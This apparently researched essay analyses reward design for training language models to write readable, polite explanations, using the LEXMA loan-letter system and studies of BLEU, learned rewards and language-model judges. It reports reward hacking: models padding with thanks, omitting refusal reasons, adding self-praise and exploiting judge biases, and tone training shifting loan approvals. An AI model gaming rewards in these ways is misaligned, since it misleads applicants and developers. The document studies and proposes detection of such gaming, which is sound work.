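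With such a list, "Your application was declined because your debts are too high" has a density of zero, while "I think your application was declined, perhaps because your debts are too high" has a density of 23%. The second version leaves the applicant unsure why the bank refused them, and even whether it did. A KL penalty would do little to stop a model from adding such phrases, because they are common.

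## A loan-explanation model trained on both scores and judged by readers

Cheng and colleagues used a count of polite phrases and a reading grade as rewards, then asked people to judge the resulting letters. Their system, LEXMA, reads a mortgage application, decides whether to approve it, and explains the decision to either a loan officer or the applicant. They built it on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba.

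The applications date from 2024 and come from records that US lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Each has 41 pieces of information, such as the loan amount, the applicant's income and the value of the property. Cheng and colleagues left out race, ethnicity and sex, although the example they print still includes the share of minority residents in the neighbourhood. The public records don't include detailed credit histories, so LEXMA's explanations to applicants can't include missed payments as a reason, even if that is why the lender refused. A decision counts as "correct" if it matches the lender's, and lenders approved about 75% of the applications.

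### Separate weights for decisions and tone

Training had three stages. In the first, Qwen3-4B learned to imitate decisions and explanations that OpenAI's GPT-5 had written for 30,000 applications. When GPT-5 got a decision wrong, the researchers told it so and had it write a new decision and explanation that didn't mention the first attempt. With only two possible decisions, GPT-5 then had to justify the one it had just rejected. Its error rate on the test applications suggests that this happened for about a third of the training examples.

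The second stage used GRPO on 15,000 applications, with a reward of 1 for matching the lender's decision and 0 otherwise. It trained only a decision adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The third stage trained another adapter for tone, using 1,000 applications and about two hours of computing. The decision adapter stayed on during this stage with its weights frozen. Messages to loan officers use only the decision adapter, and letters to applicants use both.

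At every stage, the model writes its private reasoning first, then the explanation, then the decision. Cheng and colleagues chose this order so that rewarding correct decisions would also reward the explanations that lead to them. Because the decision comes last, a change in how the model writes explanations can also change what it decides.

### The reward for one letter

The tone reward has two parts, each worth up to one point:

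reward = (1 if the Flesch-Kincaid grade is at most 8, otherwise 0) + min(1, 4 × politeness density)

Take this refusal:

"Thank you for applying for a mortgage. We cannot approve your loan because your monthly debts take up more than half of your income. Please try to pay off a credit card before you apply again. We appreciate your patience."

It has 40 words and 56 syllables in four sentences, so its grade is 0.39 × 10 + 11.8 × 1.4 − 15.59 = 4.8. That earns the full point for readability. Cheng and colleagues give "thank you", "appreciate" and "please" as examples of politeness markers. If those are the only markers and each word counts as one token, the density is 4/40, or 10%, which earns 0.4 for politeness. The total is 1.4 out of 2.

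Full marks for politeness require a quarter of all the tokens to belong to markers. Cheng and colleagues say they want letters that are polite without being overloaded with stock phrases, but a quarter is a lot. Here is what some simple edits do to the reward:

| Version of the letter | Words | Marker words | Grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 40 | 4 | 4.8 | 1.40 |
| With a second reason: "The home also costs more than we can lend on your income." | 52 | 4 | 4.4 | 1.31 |
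| Without any reason | 28 | 4 | 4.4 | 1.57 |
| With "Thank you." added four times | 48 | 12 | 2.5 | 2.00 |

All four versions pass the readability test, so only the density separates them, and it again favours saying less.

LEXMA's list of markers must be longer than this, because its letters have an average density of 0.22. If thanks were the only markers, a 100-word letter would need about 11 of them to reach that density. Cheng and colleagues cite a taxonomy from Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues that also includes "you" and "we", which are both common in letters to applicants. If LEXMA's list includes "we", "you" and "your", the refusal above has 11 marker words and already earns the full 2 points.

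These words are weak signs of courtesy, though. In the Stanford ratings, requests containing "you" averaged only +0.05 and those containing "we" +0.08, while requests with a sentence starting with "you" averaged −0.30. On the longer list, "You owe too much and you earn too little" has a density of 0.22. The software version of the taxonomy, described in Conversational Featurizer's *Politeness Strategies*, even extracts negative words and direct questions. Cheng and colleagues don't say which strategies they counted, so it is hard to know how polite an explanation with a density of 0.22 would sound.

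### Grade and politeness at each stage

The table gives the averages for letters to applicants. The last column is an estimate that assumes bell-shaped distributions.

| Model | Flesch-Kincaid grade | Politeness density | Letters at grade 8 or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 6.87 | 0.223 | 70% |
| After decision training | 9.37 | 0.169 | 12% |
| After tone training | 5.95 | 0.223 | 97% |

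The untrained model already wrote fairly plain, polite letters, because the prompt given to all the models asked for "a polite, encouraging tone with clear, jargon-free language". The letters became harder to read and less polite in the next stages of training. Tone training reversed this, so its main effect was to repair earlier damage. Cheng and colleagues suspect that decision training caused the damage, but they don't give average readability and politeness scores for the model that had only imitated GPT-5, so the imitation may have contributed.

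The scores show no sign that the model began adding excessive thanks to its letters. The highest marker density in any letter was 33% after tone training, compared with 36% for the untrained model. The average grade ended up two grades below the pass mark of 8, although going below 8 earns no extra reward. One possible reason is that short courteous sentences raise the density and lower the grade at the same time, as in the version of the refusal with four extra thank-yous.

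### More approvals after tone training

Cheng and colleagues report that tone training barely changed the decisions. For letters to applicants, accuracy fell from 84.0% to 82.5%, while F1, which combines precision and recall, stayed at 0.893.

However, precision fell and recall rose, as happens when a model approves more applications. Precision, the share of LEXMA's approvals that the lender had also approved, went from 0.898 to 0.830. Recall, the share of the lender's approvals that LEXMA also approved, went from 0.889 to 0.967.

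The paper doesn't give the number of approvals, but it can be inferred. Suppose the test set has 1,000 applications and lenders approved 750 of them:

- Before tone training, LEXMA correctly approved 750 × 0.889 = 667. Its approvals in total were 667 ÷ 0.898 = 743, so 76 were wrong.
- After tone training, it correctly approved 750 × 0.967 = 725. Its approvals in total were 725 ÷ 0.830 = 873, so 148 were wrong.

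| Per 1,000 applications (inferred) | Before tone training | After tone training |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, as the lender did | 667 | 725 |
| Approved, but the lender refused | 76 | 148 |
| Refused, but the lender approved | 83 | 25 |
| Refused, as the lender did | 174 | 102 |

If this inference is right, LEXMA's approvals rose from 74% to 87% of applications, and its wrong approvals roughly doubled, from 30% to 59% of the people whom lenders had refused. Accuracy hardly changed because wrong refusals fell by almost as much as wrong approvals rose. F1 didn't reflect the change either, because it doesn't count correct refusals. A program that approved everyone would get an F1 of 0.857.

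The calculation assumes that lenders approved 75% of the test cases. Cheng and colleagues give that figure for the whole dataset, and the accuracies they report for the test set imply a share of 75% to 76%. The calculation can't show whether another training run would shift the decisions in the same way.

Training the tone adapter can change the model's loan decisions even when the decision adapter is frozen. The tone adapter changes layers that process every token, including the decision, and GRPO makes the whole output more or less likely according to the tone of the explanation. A plain, polite approval is probably easier to write than a plain, polite refusal, which has to give reasons. Suppose the model writes eight drafts for a borderline application. Four approve it and score 1.9 for tone, and four refuse it and score 1.6. The mean is 1.75, so the approvals get an advantage of +0.15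 and the refusals −0.15. Training then makes the word "Approved" more likely, even though the reward scores only tone. Shapira and colleagues' result about sycophancy depends on the same effect.

This explanation is untested, because Cheng and colleagues don't report the tone reward separately for approvals and refusals. One of their checks is consistent with it, though. When they used the tone adapter with the prompt for loan officers, precision and recall barely changed, and the inferred approval rate rose only from 74% to 75%. The large shift appeared in letters to applicants, the only kind of text the tone adapter had been trained on.

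The shift undermines one of the system's main aims, to give officers and applicants different explanations of the same decision. In the deployment Cheng and colleagues propose, the officer's version approves about 74% of applications and the applicant's version about 87%, so the two must disagree on at least 13% of applications. A loan officer makes the final decision in their workflow and might catch some of these disagreements. A simpler solution would be for the decision adapter to decide first and the tone adapter to then write a letter explaining that decision.

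### What the readers compared

For the reader study, Cheng and colleagues recruited 110 people through Prolific, an online survey platform, and excluded two who had finished too quickly. The remaining 108 each saw about five applications. Every application came with a short summary and two letters in random order, one from untrained Qwen3-4B and one from the final model. The readers said which letter they would rather receive as the applicant and rated both on seven five-point scales.

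They chose the final model's letter in 418 of 536 comparisons, or 78%. Answers from the same person aren't independent, but the preference is too strong to be chance. Even counting each person as a single observation, the confidence interval would run from about 70% to 86%. The ratings also improved on every scale:

| Scale | Untrained model | Final model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 3.69 | 4.45 | 0.76 |
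| Actionability | 3.44 | 4.05 | 0.61 |
| Politeness | 4.12 | 4.59 | 0.46 |
| Reasonableness | 3.76 | 4.22 | 0.45 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.74 | 4.14 | 0.40 |
| Clarity | 3.84 | 4.21 | 0.38 |
| Fairness | 4.18 | 4.55 | 0.37 |

These are good results for the system as a whole, but they say little about the tone reward. The readers never saw letters from the model as it was just before tone training. The two models they did compare had the same average politeness density, 0.223, yet readers rated the final model almost half a point more polite. Whatever they were responding to, it wasn't the number of markers. (The mix may have changed, with more thanks and fewer instances of "you", but a density can't show that.)

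Readability doesn't explain much either. The two models' average grades differed by less than one, and in Duffy and U'Ren's experiments a difference of six grades hardly affected comprehension. Clarity, the scale closest to what the readability reward was meant to improve, had the second-smallest gain. Apart from overall satisfaction, the largest gain was in actionability, which neither part of the reward measures.

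The model's messages to loan officers had no tone training. Three mortgage professionals, each with at least 14 years of experience, compared the untrained and tuned models on ten applications each. They preferred the tuned model in 24 of 30 comparisons, or 80%, about the same as the applicants' 78%. They rated its decisions much more appropriate (3.9 against 2.2) and its messages more focused on the relevant risks (4.4 against 3.4). In the example Cheng and colleagues print, someone with an income of $42,000 wanted to refinance $205,000. The untrained model approved the loan, but the tuned model refused it because the income couldn't support the debt. The lender had also refused it. The sample is small and the professionals' task differed from the applicants', but the result shows that readers can clearly prefer tuned messages even without a tone reward.

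### Other reasons to prefer the final letters

One likely reason is that the final model made better decisions. The untrained model matched the lender's decision on only 63% of applications when writing to applicants, compared with 82.5% for the final model. A letter that explains a bad decision will probably seem less reasonable, fair and trustworthy, however well it is written. The final model was also trained to imitate thousands of explanations by GPT-5, a much larger model, and may have learned better ways to organise a letter or give advice.

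The final model also approved more applications: about 87%, compared with about 58% for the untrained model, by the same calculation as before. People tend to judge a decision more favorably when it benefits them. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020), 579 Mechanical Turk workers were randomly told that an algorithm had passed or failed them for a qualification that gives access to better-paid work. Those who "failed" rated the algorithm 1.04 points less fair on a seven-point scale. Showing people that the algorithm made far more errors for some groups than others lowered the rating by only 0.41 points. In *AI Resource Allocation* (Esch, Werner and colleagues, 2025), a study with 929 participants, a favorable outcome was also the strongest single predictor of how fair and trustworthy people thought an AI system was.

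A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the readers' applications resembled the test set, and readers chose the approval whenever the two letters disagreed and picked at random otherwise. The final model would win 50% plus half the 29-point difference in approvals, or about 65%, even if its letters were no better written. Real readers are less single-minded, since they saw a summary of each application and may have objected to unwise approvals. An effect as large as the one on Mechanical Turk would raise the fairness rating by about 0.2 on LEXMA's five-point scale, a little over half of the 0.37 gain that Cheng and colleagues found.

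The two models also ran at different temperatures. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At 1, the program draws from the model's probabilities, and at 0 it always takes the most likely token. Cheng and colleagues ran the untrained model at 1, to match the only setting that GPT-5 allowed, and the final model at 0. Qwen, the Alibaba team that makes the model, recommends 0.6 when the model reasons before answering, and warns that always taking the most likely token can cause poor performance and endless repetition. Neither model ran as recommended, but the untrained one was more likely to make poor word choices by chance. The lowest grade and density among the untrained model's letters were both exactly 0, which suggests that at least one letter was blank or broken.

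The actionability ratings also don't show whether following the advice would get anyone a loan, because readers judged only whether the next steps were concrete and doable. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) tested 20 language models for this problem using exact rules, such as those for public housing and US student aid. In one example, a family has too many assets to qualify and also owns a suitable home, and either is enough for a refusal. The model's explanation mentions only the assets, so a family that follows it would spend down their savings, apply again and be refused because of the home. Of the explanations that fully covered at least one true reason for refusal, 37% would have left the person refused even after fixing everything the explanation cited. Most of these cases had several reasons for refusal.

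Mortgage lending has no published rule that would allow such an exact test, but a developer could change each application in the way the letter advises and run the decision model again. This check would be especially useful for LEXMA because its tone reward penalizes mentioning a second reason, as the 12-word addition to the refusal letter showed.

### A comparison that would isolate the tone reward

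The most direct test would compare letters the model writes just before and just after tone training. The decision adapter would decide each application once, and both versions of the model would write a letter for that decision at the same temperature, so readers couldn't favour one version for giving better news or making better decisions. The sample should include plenty of refusals, with separate results for them, because a refusal is harder to write politely and its reasons matter more to the applicant.

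Even then, readers might prefer the later letters because of the extra training rather than the reward. Ibrahim and colleagues used their cold-style models to rule out a similar problem. For LEXMA, the equivalent would be another adapter trained on the same 1,000 applications with a random reward. Two more adapters, one rewarded only for readability and one only for politeness, would show which half of the reward readers responded to. Researchers could also prompt the earlier model to use short sentences and a courteous tone, since prompting sometimes worked as well as training in Qiu and colleagues' work on health answers.

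Readers could also compare letters from the untrained model with letters from the model just before tone training, again with the decisions and temperature held fixed. The model just before tone training had the worst grade and the lowest density of the three. If readers still preferred its letters, the content of the explanations would be the more likely cause of the 78%.

Ratings alone would not show whether applicants understood the letters. Researchers could ask people to read a refusal, then explain in their own words why the lender turned down the application and what they would do next. Someone who didn't know which model wrote the letter could then check those answers against the lender's reasons. Adding four thank-yous to a letter would not improve its result on this test, but leaving out the reason for the refusal would make it fail.

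## Learned rewards and language-model judges as replacements

Neither half of LEXMA's tone reward checks whether a letter explains the decision. To build a reward that responds to content, a developer can train a scoring model on people's ratings, give a language-model judge written criteria, or compare each draft with a reference (a good answer prepared in advance). Some systems combine these methods.

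### A small model trained on ratings

*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PrefBERT, a scorer with 150 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as the reward model it is compared with. PrefBERT takes a reference answer and a new answer and predicts how the new one would be rated from 1 to 5. It was trained on 19,000 rated examples. Its input doesn't include the question, so its only information about what a particular answer should cover comes from the reference.

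The researchers used GRPO to train a small Qwen model on each of four rewards. Two were overlap metrics: ROUGE-L, which counts shared words in the same order, and BERTScore, which compares words by meaning. Four of the researchers then rated answers to 150 prompts without knowing which model had written them.

| Reward | Answers rated 4 or 5 | Words per answer | Answers with formatting such as bullets |
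|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 37.8% | 194 | 29% |
| ROUGE-L | 41.7% | 182 | 22% |
| BERTScore | 41.5% | 180 | 24% |
| PrefBERT | 51.0% | 258 | 81% |
| Large reward model | 31.7% | 710 | 67% |

The 51.0% can't be a correct average, because the model trained with PrefBERT got 60%, 55% and 55% on the three sets of questions. Weighting the sets equally gives 57% for that model and 41% to 43% for the starting model and the models trained with the two overlap metrics. PrefBERT still leads after this correction, but the small gain from the overlap metrics disappears. Some of PrefBERT's lead may come from formatting, since raters often noted that the formatted answers were more readable. A developer could instead ask for bullets in the prompt.

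The large reward model did worst because its scores rose with length. By step 60 of training, the answers had reached the limit of 1,024 tokens. When GPT-4 replaced the human raters, it gave a 4 or 5 to 71.6% of these long answers and to 70.7% of PrefBERT's. A developer who checked the reward model's scores only against GPT-4's ratings would have missed the problem, but a word count would have exposed it.

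### Word overlap with a good answer

Yapei Chang, who worked on PrefBERT, also led a study in which a cruder overlap score did well. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, used BLEU, which researchers designed for checking translations:

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the draft's words that also appear in the reference, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the same shares for sequences of two, three and four words. The brevity penalty is 1 if the draft is longer than the reference, and otherwise exp(1 − reference length ÷ draft length).

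One test compared BLEU's choices with users' choices on about 900 pairs of chatbot answers. Always choosing the longer answer matched the user's choice 65.1% of the time. BLEU with references from five strong models matched it 74.2% of the time, close to the 76.7% for a reward model with eight billion parameters. With a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, BLEU matched over 72% of the time, but with one from a tiny Qwen model it matched only 60.9%, worse than choosing by length.

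They then trained three models with GRPO. The table gives averages over four tests of following instructions, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge:

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tried |
| Imitating the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Learned reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

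In a blind comparison of 120 pairs of answers, one researcher rated the BLEU-trained model's answer as better than or tied with that of the model trained with a reward model in 67.5% of pairs, and another did so in 52.5%. The second researcher therefore preferred the other model's answer in 47.5% of pairs, and may have preferred it more often than the BLEU-trained model's, because the 52.5% includes ties. The result is consistent with the two models being equally good but doesn't establish it.

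Both kinds of training also produced repetitive openings. The smaller Qwen model began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!" after BLEU training and 70.6% with "Sure!" after training on the reward model. "Certainly!" appears in under 1% of the references, so BLEU wasn't rewarding it. The researchers suspect that GRPO amplified a tendency already latent in Qwen.

Jiang and colleagues got much worse results from BLEU. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with BLEU as the reward averaged 31.6 on their tests, against 37.3 with a learned reward model. The choice of prompts may explain part of the disagreement. Jiang and colleagues chose prompts at random, while Chang and colleagues used the 5,000 prompts, out of 50,000, on which the starting model's BLEU was lowest. In a smaller trial, training on hard prompts like these gave an average score of 45.3, compared with 40.7 for random prompts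 and 33.4 for easy ones, which was below the untrained model's score. The two studies also used different references, reward models and tests.

### Why a reference makes a crude score useful

Suppose the reference for a refusal letter is "We refused your loan because your monthly debts take up more than half of your income." The table scores some drafts against it, ignoring punctuation and the smoothing that programs often add to BLEU:

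| Draft | BLEU | Flesch-Kincaid grade |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 1.00 | 5.4 |
| "We refused your loan." | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| The reference with "less" instead of "more" | 0.82 | 5.4 |
| "Your application failed because over half of what you earn goes on debt repayments." | 0.00 | 7.6 |

A reward for a low reading grade level favours the letter that gives no reason. BLEU scores that letter near zero because it is only a quarter of the reference's length. But BLEU gives a high score to the letter whose reason makes no sense, and zero to an accurate paraphrase. Extra references can raise the paraphrase's score, since one of them may use similar words.

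Overlap with a reference answer is also harder to game than a readability score. A model trained on readability can learn to end every answer with a stock phrase such as "All rights reserved." No single phrase matches every reference, and the model can't see the reference while it writes, so the most dependable way to raise its score is to include the facts and terms that a good answer would contain. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, a user asks for the world's population in 2000. An answer giving 6.1 billion gets a BLEU of 0.18 and one giving 6.955 billion gets 0.10, partly because only the first figure matches the reference.

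This advantage depends on good references. It also weakens in areas such as mathematics, where correct answers can look very different from one another and BLEU scores agreed poorly with human judgments.

### Checking for key points

Instead of matching every word, Jiang and colleagues have a language model list the key points in a reference and pick out short keywords for each. The keywords make up about 15% of the reference. During training, a program finds them in the draft and scores each key point:

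score = length of the longest matching sequence of keywords ÷ length of the longer keyword list

For a refusal, the keywords might be "monthly debts", "half" and "income". A draft with all three in that order scores 1, and one that omits "half" scores 2/3. A draft that lists all three twice scores 3/6, so repetition lowers the score. The program averages these scores over the key points, then averages the result with a style score from small programs that check features such as length and formatting.

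The penalty for repetition was essential. When the researchers dropped it and rewarded only the share of keywords present, the model wrote very long answers to include more of them. Its average test score fell from 31.1 to 17.8, about the same as with no content reward (18.1). Removing the style checks lowered the score only to 28.3.

Preparing the checks cost $21.36 in language-model fees. The method could suit loan letters, because Cheng and colleagues already had GPT-5's explanations to use as references. If the key points came from those explanations, mentioning a second reason for refusal could raise the reward instead of lowering it. However, the checks don't test reasoning. "Your monthly debts are under half of your income" would get full marks because it contains all three keywords in order.

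### Answers that praise themselves

Creative writing rarely has a reference that every good answer should resemble, so developers often use a learned reward alone. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on Chinese writing tasks with a reward model that gives each answer a single score. The Qwen model learned to add passages explaining how well its answer met the user's request, even when the answer didn't meet it.

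They compared this with a pairwise judge, a language model that reads two drafts, writes criteria and a critique, and scores both from 0 to 10. For each prompt, the training program picks one draft at random as the standard. A draft that beats it gets +1 and any other gets −1. If nearly all drafts win or nearly all lose, the program discards all the drafts for that prompt.

| Model | Average length | Length of self-justification |
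|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, no reward | 1,251 | 125 |
| Single-number reward model | 1,872 | 417 |
| Pairwise judge | 1,292 | 58 |

Self-justification made up 22% of the text from the model trained on the single-number reward and 4% of the text from the model trained with the pairwise judge, though the paper doesn't give the unit of length. The single-number model also sometimes wrote gibberish. It still scored higher than the pairwise model on a public writing test (8.87 against 8.29), but it scored lower on the company's own test (2.83 against 3.84).

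On a set of creative-writing comparisons, the pairwise judge predicted people's choices correctly 57.5% of the time, against 64.7% for the single-number model. Accuracy on finished texts was therefore a poor guide to which reward would train better, as it was for sentence length in readability formulas.

It isn't clear that comparing drafts in pairs caused the improvement, because the pairwise judge also wrote critiques, learned from different data and used a different training algorithm. Human ratings also provide only weak evidence for the pairwise judge. When people compared models that had both started from a fine-tuned version, they rated the one trained with the pairwise judge better in 28 cases, worse in 18 and the same in 120, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

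Pairwise judges can also favor a draft because of its position. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the higher score to the draft shown first about 60% of the time. Jia and colleagues trained their judge on every pair in both orders to reduce this bias.

### Judges with written criteria

A rubric, or list of written criteria, makes a judge's task more specific. For example, *Learned-Rule-Augmented Large Language Model Evaluators* (2025) includes an essay rubric whose lowest band describes writing as "unclear to incoherent" and whose highest requires a clear focus and relevant details. *Writer-R1* (2026) converts such ratings into a reward by dividing the points earned by the points available, so 6 out of 10 for one criterion and 3 out of 5 for another give 9/15, or 0.6. If the scoring fails, the draft gets 0.4. That default is risky because a draft that would earn 0.3 scores higher if it makes the judge's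 output unusable.

Real judges have many overlapping biases, which makes it hard to tell what a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore introduced known biases. One judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a set format. They trained a small Qwen model with each bonus on two kinds of task. In six of the eight runs, the total reward kept rising while the rubric score levelled off or fell.

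The bonus for blessings resembles a reward for polite phrases. On a test of health answers, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without any bonus, and 43.2 after training with the bonus for blessings, so the bonus erased nearly all of the improvement. With the bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1. On general instructions, the model never learned to add blessings, perhaps because they appeared too rarely there for training to reinforce them.

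How soon a model exploited a bonus depended on whether the rewarded feature was already more common in good answers. In the first 60 steps on general instructions, the favoured words were slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones, and the model began exploiting them at step 116. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, and the model didn't begin exploiting it until step 478. Thanks and apologies probably appear often in good answers to customers, so a model might begin exploiting a bonus for them early.

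### Judges and difficult prose

A judge may also favour text that is harder to read. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) studied 99,277 journal articles that British universities had submitted for a national research assessment. ChatGPT models rated each article's quality from its title and abstract, and the study correlated these ratings with the abstracts' Flesch-Kincaid grades.

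Abstracts that were harder to read got significantly higher ChatGPT scores in 23 of 34 fields and lower ones in one. The experts' scores rose with difficulty in nine fields and fell in six, including education and politics. The experts' scores for individual articles no longer exist, so the study used each department's average, which tends to weaken the correlations. But the pattern was similar in six health and life-science fields where Thelwall had scored 500 articles per field himself. In clinical medicine, for instance, reading difficulty correlated 0.33 with ChatGPT's scores and 0.12 with Thelwall's.

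In several of the scientific and medical fields, the difficulty of an abstract's language correlated more weakly with citations than with ChatGPT's scores, and the correlation with citations was usually negative. Better research should attract more citations, so this suggests that the higher scores don't simply reflect better research being written in harder language. But the study can't establish that difficult wording caused the higher scores, because nobody rewrote an abstract and had ChatGPT rate it again.

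ChatGPT was rating research quality here, not clarity. Language-model judges asked directly about readability matched people's ratings better than the formulas did. A developer who wants plain letters should ask the judge how easily an applicant could follow the letter, because asking about overall quality might reward letters that are harder to follow.

### Costs and weaknesses compared

Learned rewards can slow training less than the usual argument for rules implies. Jiang and colleagues timed each training step with a small model. Compared with random rewards, BLEU took 0.7% longer, a judge with a checklist 6.1% and a large reward model 8.3%. The differences are presumably small because generating the answers takes most of the time. Scoring a single answer with BLEU is up to 48 times faster than with a reward model, but this saves little of the total training time. Exploits can add more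 time than the scoring does. In the PrefBERT study, training with the large reward model took ten hours longer than with the other rewards because the answers had become so long.

The agreement figures below come from different collections, so only those from the same collection are comparable. The formulas and criteria-based judges were used to score the same science summaries, and BLEU and the large reward model were used to rank the same chatbot answers.

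| Reward | Main cost | Agreement with readers | Known or likely exploits | Ease of inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability formula | Almost none | Kendall 0.02 to 0.24 | Extra full stops, filler, missing content | Anyone can recount |
| Count of polite phrases | Almost none | Better for thanks than for hedges | Extra thanks, shorter explanations | Anyone can recount |
| BLEU | Good references | 74% of choices, with five references | Small changes that reverse the meaning | A program can list the matches |
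| Key points from references | References and a model to extract the points | Not measured directly | Padding with keywords, if repetition is free | Anyone can read the checks |
| PrefBERT | References and rated examples | Best results of four rewards in blind ratings | None reported, but heavy formatting | Hard |
| Large reward model | Many human comparisons, unless a public model will do | 77% of choices | Length, self-justification | Hard |
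| Judge with criteria | A large model reads every draft | Kendall 0.34 to 0.44 | Self-praise, favoured phrases | Readable criteria, opaque scores |
| Pairwise judge | A large model compares every draft with another | 55% to 58% on two sets of writing | Order of the drafts | Readable critiques, which may not explain the score |

For explanations with a known set of facts, rewarding a model for covering key points looks like the best place to start, because the reward depends on content and a person can check the points. This reward doesn't measure clarity, so a developer would still need a language-model judge or human readers for that.

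### Simple rules as filters and alarms

A readability score is more trustworthy when the model isn't trained to improve it. A lender could leave the grade out of the reward and use it to stop unusually difficult letters before they go out. Short sentences can easily lower a letter's average grade, so the filter should also flag the longest sentence. It should send flagged letters to a person instead of rejecting them automatically, since a long sentence may contain a useful explanation.

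Simple counts can also help detect reward hacking during training. Wang, Hao and colleagues identify when it starts partly by the share of high-scoring answers that contain the exploited feature. A developer can track that share for any feature a program can detect, such as thanks, bullets or "Certainly!", and should read the outputs if the share and the reward rise together. Keeping such checks out of the reward is safer, since the check for junk endings in scientific abstracts did little good as part of the reward.

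An alarm can detect changes only in the quantities the developer chose to measure. LEXMA's approvals appeared to rise after tone training, which a count of approvals would have shown but its grade and politeness density did not.
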